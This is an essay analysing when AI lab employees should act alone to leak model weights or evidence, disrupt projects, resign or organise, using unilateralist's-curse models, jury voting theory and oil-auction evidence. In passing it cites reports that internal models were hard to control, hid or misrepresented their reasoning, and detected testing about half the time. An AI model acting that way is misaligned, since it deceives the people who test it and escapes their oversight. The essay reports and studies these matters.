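Anonymous sources have less reason to please their employers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, because the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Sources also said some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

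Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep the most capable models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

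Much of this could be disagreement about facts, since people who want the same things might still disagree about whether researchers can solve the problem in time. But researchers and employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which would be a difference in values. Employees at several companies also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which would be a mistake about facts. Showing executives the test results might change their minds if they are mistaken about the risks, but probably wouldn't if they care more about profits.

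A report like this can establish that some insiders hold a view, particularly when several sources describe it independently, but not how many do. OpenAI and Anthropic together have roughly 16,000 employees, so even if every source worked at one of them, Mills probably heard from fewer than one employee in 500. Some of the sources were outside the companies. The sources' claim that "many" employees share these fears is an estimate of what other people think, and someone on a safety team may mostly hear the opinions of other safety researchers. Worried employees may also be more willing than contented ones to contact a journalist.

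For the model, though, the size of the majority may matter less than whether a small group has unusual values. Some sources described colleagues who wanted to stop all training, and those colleagues might place extra value on disruption. But Mills doesn't report that any of them would consider it, and an employee can want her company to stop and still think disrupting its work would be wrong.

A better test would separate facts from values. A lab, or preferably an outsider employees trust, could describe exactly what a leak would cause and ask employees whether they would want that to happen. Because everyone would be judging the same effects, differences in their answers would mostly reflect values. This test could still miss a small group. If a random sample of 300 employees answered honestly and none had unusual values, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of the staff could still have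 them. In a company of 1,000, that is ten people, which was enough to raise the risk in the earlier example from 3% to 23%.

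## Whether a single act is decisive

Ten people with unusual values can raise the risk that much only if any one of them can bring about the action alone. The model's assumption that a single act is decisive combines four conditions: one person can complete the action, a colleague who then does the same thing adds no further good or harm, nobody can undo it, and its value does not depend on who takes it. If nobody can undo the action, a mistake does more harm but is no more likely. If any of the other three conditions fails, the formula has to change.

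### Comparing the three kinds of action

Releasing model weights to the public comes closest to meeting all four conditions. One copy is enough, and a second employee who posts the same file adds almost nothing. Nobody can recall the copies that strangers have made. The model runs the same whether a contractor or the chief scientist released it. Handing the weights privately to one organisation is different, because a second recipient would add to the effect and much depends on who receives them.

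Whether a single leak is decisive depends on what it reveals. A rival who learns a training method can test it, so he doesn't need to trust the person who disclosed it. Evidence of danger has to persuade people who may be unable to check it, and the company can deny it or say the evidence lacks context. Mark Klein's allegations about AT&T had little effect until Edward Snowden supplied proof years later. A second insider can therefore change a leak's effect by confirming it or disclosing what the first insider left out.

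Some leaked documents need less support. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating. One of his objections is that government orders to stop training a model would expire after 45 days. If the text is genuine, readers can judge that objection from the wording without knowing who leaked it.

The leaker's reputation matters when the evidence is harder to interpret. Suppose a warning from a senior scientist would be worth +1 because governments would act on it. The same warning from any of 20 junior colleagues would be worth −1, because the company could dismiss it and the public would take the next warning less seriously. The chance that at least one junior colleague wrongly goes ahead is 97%. By the time the senior scientist decides, the company may already have discredited the story.

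Disruption usually meets the fewest conditions. One person may be able to cause a short delay, but her colleagues can repair the damage, and a second disruption would add to the delay. An employee deciding whether disruption would do good should therefore estimate the value of a delay, which may be far less than the value of stopping the project. She should also consider how the company would react. If she works on safety, it may trust the rest of the safety team less.

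| Action | Is one person enough? | Would a second act add nothing? | Is it impossible to undo? | Is its value the same whoever acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing weights publicly | Yes, unless a second person must approve | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosing a technical method | Yes, if she knows all of it | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Disclosing evidence of danger | Sometimes | No | Partly | No |
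| Disrupting a project | Only for a short delay | No | No | Mostly |

### When an action needs several people

If nobody will believe a leak until a second insider confirms it, one mistaken employee can't do the harm alone. The formula extends easily to such cases. Write k for the number of people the action needs, and p for the chance that one person wrongly favours it, which is 1 − F(−V*). If errors are independent, the chance that at least k of N people favour it is

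P = 1 − the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of (N choose j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j)

Here (N choose j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of N. The sum adds the chance that nobody favours the action, the chance that exactly one person does, and so on up to k − 1 people. When k is 1, only the first term remains, which gives the original formula.

When 1,000 people consider an action worth −3, each has a 0.135% chance (p) of favouring it. The chance that nobody favours it is 26%, that exactly one person does is 35%, and that exactly two do is 24%. The chance that the action happens is therefore 74% if it takes one person, 39% if it takes two and 15% if it takes three. The table also shows the results when ρ, the correlation between people's errors, is 0.5.

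| People needed (k) | Independent errors | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 17% |
| 2 | 39% | 11% |
| 3 | 15% | 8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 5% |

Correlation between employees' errors makes a mistaken action less likely when one person can take it alone, as before, but about four times as likely when it needs five people, because whatever misled one employee has often misled several colleagues too.

The benefit of needing a second person also depends on how harmful the action is and how many people have access. Among 1,000 people, an action worth −2 has about 23 mistaken supporters on average, so requiring two makes almost no difference. For an action worth −4, requiring two people cuts the risk from 3% to 0.05%. If access spreads to 5,000 people, the two-person risk rises to 1.1%, about 23 times as high. When the risk is small, it grows roughly with the number of people who have access (N) if one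 person can act alone, but with the square of N if two are needed, because the risk then depends on the number of possible pairs.

These figures rest on the assumptions that everyone who favours the action finds the others and that each judges separately. The first assumption overstates the risk, since people planning a leak can't advertise for partners. The second can understate it, because an employee deciding whether to confirm a colleague's leak already knows that the colleague thought it worthwhile, and may join in for that reason.

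### What a second person's approval does

A company can raise k by requiring a second person's approval before anyone copies model weights. How well this works depends on who gives the approval.

With 1,000 people and an action worth −3, the risk would be the 39% shown in the table if an employee could choose any like-minded colleague. But to find that colleague, she would have to reveal her plan to many others who would refuse and might report her. If everyone who favoured the action could ask only ten randomly chosen colleagues, the risk would be 1.8%. If one named approver judged every request for herself, it would be 0.1%.

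A named approver also protects against correlated errors. The action can't happen unless she favours it, so the risk can't exceed her own 0.135% chance of being wrong, however many of her colleagues make the same mistake.

The approver provides weak protection if she doesn't really judge the requests. If there is a 10% chance that she would approve anything a colleague asked for, out of friendship or haste, the risk rises from 0.1% to 7.5%. Collusion has the same effect on any rule of this kind. Two employees who have agreed to approve each other's requests amount to one person acting alone, so k is back to 1.

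Few labs are likely to give 1,000 people access to their weights, and the second-approval rule works better in a smaller group. With 100 people and an action worth −3, the rule cuts the risk from 13% to 0.8%, even if employees can choose their approver and always find a willing one when one exists. Restricting access and requiring a second approval therefore reinforce each other.

The rule also stops some good actions, since a named approver would wrongly refuse an action worth +1 about 16% of the time. The rule can apply only to systems that the company controls. No company can make an engineer get a colleague's approval before she describes a training method from memory, so for most secrets k stays at 1 unless the audience demands corroboration.

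### When one person can block the rest

Requiring more people to agree eventually creates the opposite problem. The next table shows how often the five engineers, with independent errors, make each kind of mistake as the number who must agree goes up.

| Engineers who must agree | An action worth −1 goes ahead | An action worth +1 doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
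| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

The bottom row is a spoiler case, since any one engineer can block the other four. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so he stayed in the underworld. They also mention treaties that take effect only when every signatory ratifies them.

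A company may have good reason to accept some spoiling. If five reviewers must all approve a model's release, they will often block a good one, but they can reconsider it next month, whereas nobody can take back published weights. The company also gave the reviewers their veto.

An employee who disrupts a project gives herself a veto, and everyone else with similar access could do the same. If 50 people could each halt a project whose true value is +2, the chance that at least one wrongly does so is 68%. If the disruption only delays the project, losing a tenth of its value, and people's errors in judging the delay are also a tenth as large, the chance is still 68%, but each mistake does a tenth of the harm.

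Blocking a group's plan can benefit people outside the group. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom can destroy it by withdrawing. Society may be better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate, even if they sincerely believe that the cartel serves the common good.

### The company as the unilateralist

An employee could argue that her company is the unilateralist, because a few companies can build a dangerous model, each relies on its own judgement, and the one with the most favourable view goes ahead on everyone's behalf. An employee who stops the company would then be a check on the curse.

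Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national law, the problem can reappear between nations, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to permit it. Company rules have the same weakness, since they can settle a disagreement among a lab's staff but leave each lab free to act on its own judgement.

In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) says that testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether its model Astra was safe, partly because about half the time the model could tell it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway, she says, and since 2025 the company's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without them. This shows a company acting despite its testers' doubts, but not that the release was harmful, since not knowing whether a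 model is safe is different from knowing that it isn't. OpenAI had also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests.

The companies able to release such a model are also a skewed group. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people can't take an action only because they once judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among those who can take it would leave those people out. Researchers who refused on principle to build frontier models have none to release, so a comparison of opinions among the remaining companies would omit theirs.

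Whether the employee is a check or a unilateralist depends on the action and who can take it. If the action is releasing the model, only the companies can take it, and she isn't one of them. If it is leaking a document to prevent the release, any employee who has the document can take it, and she is one of perhaps a hundred. The company may be too likely to release the model while its employees are too likely to leak.

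Suppose any one of 100 employees could stop a release. Someone will almost certainly stop it if its true value is −2, but there is also a 90% chance that someone will wrongly stop it if its true value is +2, so whether the release is stopped is weak evidence of whether it was good. If stopping it took ten employees, they would still block nearly every release worth −2, and they would wrongly block one worth +2 only about once in 10,000 cases if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, they would wrongly block it about 7% of the time, still far less often than when any one employee could stop it.

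Stopping one company may not be enough either. Suppose five companies could each release a model worth −1 and judge its value independently. If an employee stops her own company, there is still a 50% chance that at least one of the other four goes ahead. That chance would be higher if the companies shared errors or rushed because of each other.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) objects on moral grounds to a plan in which safety-minded developers race ahead so that they, rather than somebody worse, will control the most dangerous systems. Any group that trusts its own intentions could reason this way, and he proposes asking whether the world would be better if everyone behaved as the group does. An employee who leaks information or disrupts work whenever she feels sure she is right has to answer the same question, because colleagues who feel equally sure of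 the opposite have the same access.

Bostrom and colleagues warn of a "costly tug-o-war between disagreeing agents" when both sides can undo what the other does. For example, an employee delays a project, the company restores it and restricts access, and another employee finds a different way to delay it. If each move wastes 0.1 units of value, 20 moves waste 2 units whichever side was right, and that may be more than the project was originally worth.

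People in such a contest may also be tempted to take actions that nobody can undo, where a mistake does the most harm. An employee who keeps losing disputes whose outcomes can be reversed can end the argument by publishing the document, and a company that fears another delay can end it by releasing the model early.

### Resignations

The effect of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came instead from the response to his public warnings. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), the warnings he posted on X on 8 September 2026 drew many responses from AI researchers and lawmakers in both parties.

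His departure didn't stop any project, and its influence depended on what others did next. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee's message to a group chat: "Jacob took the group chat public." A dozen employees of several companies described colleagues organising through office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and six said that some staff were urging executives to pause development. Within days Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

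Others had resigned with warnings before. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left and wrote in a letter that "the world is in peril", and the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and the risk that ChatGPT could manipulate users. In *The Curve Bends You*, thezvi credits the change of mood to the Hugging Face hack, Coxon and surrounding events together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

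David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the same week that it dismissed three safety researchers. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. thezvi notes that he was the lead writer of the report for Astra. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called him sober and thoughtful, said he hadn't approached the work from an ideological position, and accepted the core of his criticism. The same essay from a newcomer probably wouldn't have had the same effect.

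Robinson wrote that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues", so he didn't think the earlier departures had made his own pointless. Resignations with public warnings therefore fail at least three of the four conditions, because a single resignation is seldom enough, later ones add to its effect, and their value depends on who resigns.

The loss from mistaken resignations grows with the number of people who are wrong, but a single irreversible act can cause the full loss if even one person is wrong. Suppose 100 employees are each considering whether to resign. Each departure is worth −0.01, and each person's error in estimating that value has a standard deviation of 0.01. About 16 of them will wrongly leave, for a total loss of 0.16. If any one of them could instead cause a loss of 1 by a single act, and their errors about that act had a standard deviation of 1, someone would almost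 certainly do it.

One objection is that a single resignation can start all the others. thezvi calls Coxon the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people speak up once they discover that others privately agree with them. If ten colleagues are each waiting for someone else to go first, whoever does so largely determines whether the rest act. But the others can still judge for themselves. Had Coxon's colleagues thought he was wrong, they could have said so or stayed silent. One employee's comment that "It's what we've all been saying" suggests that many had formed their view before he left.

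### The dispute over stopping unilaterally

In late 2026, a public argument began over whether worried employees should follow Coxon. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for a position he opposes, which applies to countries and companies as well as individuals. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi quotes him as saying that, under SURA, employees who take the problem of controlling advanced AI seriously should quit, whether they work on safety or on making models more capable, and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.

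Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. According to thezvi's summary, he believes that without one, a large share of the good outcomes would come from careful companies using whatever lead they have to make their systems safe, which requires people inside them who take the problem seriously. On this view, calling on everyone to stop would weaken that fallback. thezvi replies that quitting while raising the alarm helps to bring about a pause and, in moderation, may help the fallback too. He accepts that extreme forms of the strategy could damage the fallback.

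They disagree mainly about the size of two effects, and both probably depend on the person. An employee with a respected name and a clear account of what she saw contributes more by speaking out than an unknown one does. The loss from her leaving depends on what she would have done if she had stayed. A rule that every worried employee should quit, or that every one should stay, doesn't account for these differences.

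Resignations also change who is left. If the 16 of 100 employees with the lowest opinion of their company resign, and opinions are normally distributed, the average opinion among the other 84 rises by 0.29 standard deviations. The company then makes its next decision with fewer doubters, although outsiders may have heard more from those who left. Alexander's concern is strongest here because, even if each resignation does little harm, they all remove doubters.

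In his follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Alexander proposes that employees who stay should organise. He argues that US labour law protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers, though strikers would not be protected from dismissal if the issue was unrelated to working conditions. He thinks the law matters less than the scarcity of top researchers, since a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of them threatened to walk out.

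A threat that needs a dozen people is much harder to make by mistake than one that needs a single person. Suppose 1,000 researchers consider a walkout worth −2.5. At least one of them will almost certainly favour it wrongly, but the chance that at least 12 do is only 2.5% if their errors are independent. If their errors are correlated with a ρ of 0.5, the chance is about 10%. The higher figure is probably more realistic, because people who organise together have usually spent weeks persuading one another.

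A walkout is also easier to reverse than a resignation, because employees could return to work if nobody joined them. Irving (2026) makes a similar argument about companies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, where a lab could stop training more capable models and resume if its rivals didn't follow. Alexander suggests that OpenAI staff who objected to a less transparent model design could ask organisers at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If the organisers agreed, OpenAI's executives would have less reason to claim that Anthropic would build it first.

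## What an employee should conclude from being the only one willing to act

An employee who can't consult organisers at another company, or even her own colleagues, can still consider why nobody else with her access is willing to act. The others may have judged that the action would do harm. Naive agents ignore this evidence and act whenever they estimate that the action's value is positive. A careful employee would take it into account, but how much it should deter her depends mostly on how her colleagues reach their judgements and why they have kept quiet.

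### Why only one case matters

Suppose one of the five engineers estimates that leaking the confidential file would be worth +0.5. She has no idea what the other four think, but she can reason like this:

1. If any of the others is going to leak the file, it will come out whatever she does. Her choice makes no difference in that case, so she can ignore it.
2. Her choice matters only if none of the others will leak it. She is then decisive, meaning that her choice settles the outcome.
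3. Each of the others would leak the file if his own estimate were positive. If none of them will, all four estimates must be negative.
4. The other four are as sensible and well informed as she is, so their four unfavourable estimates outweigh her mildly favourable one. She should hold back.

She can go through these steps before anyone has acted, without predicting that her colleagues will stay silent. She only has to work out what must be true in the one case where her decision counts.

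To put numbers on this, she needs a view, formed before she looks at the file, of how good leaks tend to be. Suppose again that true values are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Error then accounts for as much of the variation in estimates as the true values do, so if her estimate is +0.5, she should expect a true value of only +0.25. If the other four estimates are all negative, the expected value falls to −0.67.

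Bostrom and colleagues take the idea from auction theory. A rational bidder asks what an object will be worth if she turns out to have outbid everyone, so she offers less than her own estimate. Economists call this bid shading. Similarly, an employee considering a leak should ask what it is worth if her estimate is the highest in the group. Before vetoing a project that everyone else supports, she should ask what the project is worth if her estimate is the lowest.

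### How much more cautious to be

The engineer assumed that her colleagues were naive. If they reason as carefully as she does, they will also hold back when their estimates are only mildly positive, so she learns less from their restraint. Bostrom and colleagues therefore look for a threshold, T, that works best when everyone uses it. If all N people act only on estimates above T, the group's average gain per opportunity is

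average over V* of V* × [1 − F(T − V*)^N]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one estimate exceeds T. The best T maximizes the whole average. An employee whose estimate is exactly T should then be indifferent between acting and not acting, because the action is worth zero on average when their estimate is T and everyone else's is lower.

For this distribution of true values, and errors with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate a threshold of 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. The table extends the calculation to larger groups.

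| People able to act | Best threshold | Naive group takes an action worth −1 | Careful group takes it | Careful group misses an action worth +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 58% | 8% | 5% |
| 100 | 2.49 | over 99.9% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.23 | over 99.9% | 1.2% | under 0.1% |

Careful people make fewer mistakes in larger groups. Among 1,000 people, the highest estimate is nearly always about three points too high, so if everyone knows this, they can allow for it. In a group of five, the highest estimate's error is harder to predict, and so harder to allow for.

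The result for 1,000 people depends on knowing how errors are distributed. If errors have the heavy tails described earlier, a group using the same threshold of 3.23 would take the action worth −1 about 93% of the time, because a few people's errors would be large enough to push their estimates above the threshold.

The right threshold also depends on how colleagues decide. An engineer with four careful colleagues should act if her estimate is above 1.13. If her colleagues are naive and none of them will act, she should act only if her estimate is above about 3.3, because they would have acted on even slightly favourable evidence.

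### A version with votes

Real evidence may not come as a number. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works through a simpler version, in which each person has one private signal that the action is good or bad. It adapts a jury model from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which showed that requiring a unanimous verdict can make juries convict more innocent people. Under that rule, one juror can prevent a conviction, just as one employee can prevent a secret from being kept.

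Suppose good and bad leaks are equally common and each engineer's signal is right with probability p, independently of the others. Each engineer wants the leak to happen if the chance that it is good is above q. If q = 0.5, a bad leak does as much harm as missing a good one.

Suppose all five engineers follow their own signals, with p = 0.75. An engineer with a favourable signal is decisive only if the other four have unfavourable ones. Given n people and q = 0.5, the chance that the leak is good is then

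1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2))

Her favourable signal cancels one of the unfavourable ones, leaving n − 2, or three in this case. Each of those triples the odds that the leak is bad, bringing them to 27 to 1, so the chance that it is good is 3.6%. She should therefore ignore her signal and stay silent. This means that everyone following their own signal is not an equilibrium, because an employee would gain by changing her strategy alone.

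Universal silence isn't an equilibrium either, as long as p is greater than q. If every engineer stayed silent whatever her signal, an engineer with a favourable signal could learn nothing about the leak from the others' silence, so she would have no reason to doubt her signal. She would still see a 75% chance that the leak is good, and she should act.

In the equilibrium that treats everyone alike, people with unfavourable signals stay silent and people with favourable ones act with some probability r. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. A colleague stays silent with probability 1 − pr if the leak is good and 1 − (1 − p)r if it is bad. Someone with a favourable signal is willing to leave the decision to chance only if acting and staying silent look equally good, which requires the chance that the leak is good, given that all n − 1 colleagues stay silent, to be exactly q. That condition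 gives

x = [(1 − q)p / (q(1 − p))]^(1/(n − 1))

r = (x − 1) / (p(1 + x) − 1)

Here x is the probability that a single colleague stays silent if the leak is bad, divided by the probability that they stay silent if it is good. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, an engineer with a favourable signal should act 43% of the time in a group of five, about 15% of the time in a group of 15, and 0.2% of the time in a group of 1,000.

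With this restraint, a harmful leak is no longer practically certain in a large group, but mistakes are still common. As n grows, the chance that someone makes a bad leak approaches 42%, and the chance that nobody makes a good one approaches 19%. In a group of 1,000, about 750 people have favourable signals if the leak is good, and on average 1.65 of them act. If the leak is bad, about 250 have favourable signals, and on average 0.55 of them act. Adding people doesn't change these averages much, because each person becomes more cautious as the group grows.

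The limits depend heavily on p and q. If people required 70% confidence instead of 50% (q = 0.7), a large group would make 12% of bad leaks but miss 69% of good ones. If they required 50% confidence and their signals were right 90% of the time, the group would make 24% of bad leaks and miss 8% of good ones.

A group of 1,000 does much worse in the voting version than in the version with thresholds, where it took an action worth −1 only about 1% of the time. Every favourable signal in the voting version is equally strong, so nobody has enough evidence to outweigh her colleagues' silence. An employee who has read the same memo as everybody else is close to that position, but one who ran a decisive test herself may have the unusually strong evidence needed to pass a threshold.

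### Why the equilibrium is fragile

A mixed strategy is an odd thing to ask of an employee. She would have to let something like a die roll decide whether she risks her career, and she would have no reason of her own to follow it. Armstrong (2012) proved in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that the best strategy for identical people who can't communicate is an equilibrium, and that if this strategy is probabilistic, any one person can change her probabilities without making the expected result worse.

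Suppose one person in a group of 1,000, with the same signals as before, acts whenever her signal is favourable. The chance that a bad leak happens rises from 42% to 57%, but the chance of missing a good one falls from 19% to 5%, so on average the group does no worse. If ten people do the same, a bad leak happens 97% of the time, which outweighs the smaller chance of missing a good one. Each of the ten could correctly say that her departure from the rule would have done no harm if the other nine had followed it.

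Armstrong adds that people might do even better if they could take different roles. For example, if only one of the 1,000 ever acted on her signal, she would leak in 25% of the cases where leaking is bad and fail to leak in 25% of the cases where it is good, which is fewer mistakes in total than when everyone uses the mixed strategy. Choosing her would require agreement in advance, which is hard to arrange among people who can't openly discuss leaking.

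### Comparing notes and voting

Asking colleagues what they think is much better than inferring it from their silence. The table gives the average gain per opportunity for five people, using the same distribution of true values and errors as the threshold calculation.

| How the five decide | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Each acts on any positive estimate | 0.21 |
| One person decides for everyone | 0.28 |
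| Each uses the threshold of 1.13 | 0.33 |
| They take a majority vote | 0.35 |
| They act on the average of their estimates | 0.36 |
| They know the true value | 0.40 |

Bostrom and colleagues compare the same strategies and note that the threshold does well without any communication. In this example, it provides about four fifths of the improvement the five would get from averaging their estimates. Voting does slightly worse than averaging because a vote doesn't show how strongly each person feels.

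Talking helps more when each person has only a favourable or unfavourable signal. If signals are right 75% of the time, a majority vote among five people would approve a bad leak 10% of the time and reject a good one just as often. Under the mixed strategy, those rates are 43% and 14%. A majority vote among 1,000 people would almost never make either mistake, provided their errors were independent. Voting here is as good as pooling everything they know, because the group's only information is the number of favourable signals.

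*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) finds that letting jurors communicate can also make the unanimity rule work better. Under some conditions, jurors do best by voting honestly, and unanimous verdicts then produce fewer errors than any other voting rule. This suggests that the engineers' ability to act alone does less damage if they can share their evidence first, because an engineer who learns of four unfavourable signals no longer wants to leak.

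However, people may keep their evidence to themselves. In Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), Feddersen says that a unanimity rule apparently doesn't promote discussion as well as some people had thought. An engineer who knows that any colleague can leak the file has a reason to hide evidence that would make a leak look attractive.

Even a full discussion may not produce agreement. Bostrom and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people can't disagree if they start with the same beliefs and all know one another's resulting opinions. They doubt that real people start with the same beliefs. The LessWrong post argues that careful people can see that their colleagues' restraint is evidence even if their starting beliefs differ.

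Bostrom and colleagues suggest an imagined vote for people who can't hold a real one. An employee would act only if she judged that most of those able to act would be in favour. This works if she knows something about her colleagues' opinions. If all she has is her own favourable estimate, her best guess is that most of theirs are favourable too, so she would predict that the vote would pass and act just as a naive agent does. She can avoid this problem by asking what the action is worth if her choice determines whether it happens, because she doesn't have to guess what her colleagues think.

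### What people do in experiments

Most people have never heard of this reasoning, but some behave as if they were using it. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the jury model on groups of three and six. Each group had to decide which of two jars the experimenters were using. Each member privately drew one ball, whose colour matched the right jar 70% of the time. The researchers compared majority rule with unanimity, and also tested whether being able to take a trial vote first made a difference.

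Under unanimity, a juror who votes to convict despite a signal of innocence is like an employee who holds back despite a favourable signal. In equilibrium, without a trial vote, jurors with a signal of innocence vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. In the experiment, they did so between a third and a half of the time. Many people therefore made some allowance for being decisive, though those in groups of six made too little.

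Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts that juries will convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under majority rule, but in the experiment they convicted fewer. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual and group results by assuming that people make random errors. Under unanimity, one stray vote to acquit is enough to prevent a conviction. Similarly, one person who misunderstands the situation can leak the file, even if the rest of the group reasons well.

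Unlike an employee, the participants knew exactly how reliable their signals were. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, ran a version without that information and found that people still voted strategically. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries than earlier experiments, reports that people generally vote strategically less than the theory predicts. This matters for labs, where N may be in the hundreds and the theory prescribes much more restraint than in a group of six.

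### What oil companies did

Experienced bidders seem to do better than most participants in experiments. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) studies US government auctions of offshore oil and gas leases from 1954 to 1970. It covers areas where nobody had yet drilled, so the companies had seismic surveys but no direct knowledge of what lay underneath. It compares each bid with the tract's actual value, using records of what the tract later produced.

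The companies had to bid without knowing how many rivals they faced. A typical survey covered about 50 tracts and cost about $12 million, which six companies might share. Each company then rejected at least half the tracts and studied the rest more closely. Scouts could see which rivals were exploring an area but not which tracts they had rejected. Some companies surveyed tracts they had already rejected to mislead their competitors.

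Hendricks and colleagues divided the tracts into those with more than six potential bidders and those with six or fewer. They found that companies bid less than they expected a tract to be worth, and bid less aggressively where there was more competition. The bids were consistent with rational behaviour on the more competitive tracts, but on the others companies bid too much because they overestimated the tracts' value. The data ruled out a model in which companies ignored what winning would reveal about their rivals' estimates.

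All these auctions took place before the engineers at Atlantic Richfield described the winner's curse in 1971, so companies can learn to allow for a problem before anyone has named it. But oil companies bid on many tracts and employed specialists to value them, whereas an employee may consider a leak only once in her life.

The oil companies' behaviour also suggests how an employee should interpret the inaction of colleagues who never looked closely at the evidence. Companies dropped a tract when the first survey was discouraging, so for a given number of potential rivals, having few actual rivals was evidence that the tract was worth less. Likewise, colleagues who skimmed a file and lost interest may have seen enough to judge it, but the employee learns nothing from the silence of those who never opened it.

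### What an employee doesn't know

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this kind of calculation, because human reasoning is limited and the value of a real action can seldom be expressed as a single number.

She doesn't know N, the number of people who could act, and the rough estimates given earlier for labs could be wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose 1,000 people could act, but they all think the number is 100 and use a threshold of 2.49. The chance that someone takes an action worth −1 is then 21%, compared with 1.2% if they used the right threshold for 1,000. If only 100 people could act but they all used the threshold for 1,000, nobody would take an action worth +1 about 27% of the time, which would almost never happen with the right threshold.

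The engineer may also not know which of her colleagues have seen the evidence. When all four had read the file and would follow their signals, their silence left only a 3.6% chance that the leak was good. If each had an 80% chance of never having read it, the leak would have a 66% chance of being good, and she should act if she requires more than even odds. In a group of 20, the same assumption would give 27%, because weak evidence from each colleague's silence adds up.

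An employee with better evidence than her colleagues isn't necessarily right to act alone. If her signal is right 95% of the time and each of her four colleagues' signals is right 75% of the time, the chance that the leak is good is only 19% when all four refuse to act. If only two colleagues have seen the evidence, the chance is 68%.

Colleagues may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to the leak's value, and a single cause, such as fear, can keep them all quiet. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses a similar problem for courts whose judges may be under outside influence. An honest court and a compromised one are hardest to tell apart when the judges are unanimous, so it can make sense to acquit a defendant whom every judge votes to convict, as the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, did.

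For the engineer with four colleagues, a 10% chance that they are all too afraid to act raises the chance that the leak is good from 3.6% to 45%. With 99 colleagues who would otherwise follow their signals, the chance would be 75%, the same as if she had only her own signal. This is because about a quarter of them should have favourable signals even if the leak is bad, so it is extremely unlikely that none would act unless something was stopping them.

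Complete silence in a large group therefore shows that people aren't behaving naively, but it doesn't show why. They may be afraid, or they may be holding back because they have considered what it would mean if their own choice decided the outcome. If they are afraid, the employee learns little from their silence about whether leaking is a good idea. If they have reasoned carefully, their silence is at least weak evidence against leaking, and the threshold for acting already accounts for that. She can sometimes find out which is more likely by asking colleagues how they would view a leak that carried no risk to themselves, though asking could get her into trouble.

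An employee's own caution may also achieve little if her colleagues don't share it. If 1,000 people use the right threshold, there is a 1.2% chance that one of them takes an action worth −1. If one of them is naive, the chance is 17%, and if ten are, it is 82%. The others can't make up for the naive ten by being more cautious, because any one of the ten can act alone. Teaching employees about the unilateralist's curse could therefore work well in a team of five but do little in a company of thousands, unless nearly everyone acts on the lesson.

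### When institutions do the reasoning

Individual employees may not have to work all this out if the institutions around them already keep the problem in check. Armstrong's 2016 response to the paper uses the example of a country or city spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Most cities could probably afford it, so the model suggests that somebody will almost certainly do it. But Armstrong thinks a single city is very unlikely to go ahead over the world's objections, because countries are used to negotiating about such things. They negotiate mainly to coordinate, but in doing so they also have to share information and their estimates of the benefits.

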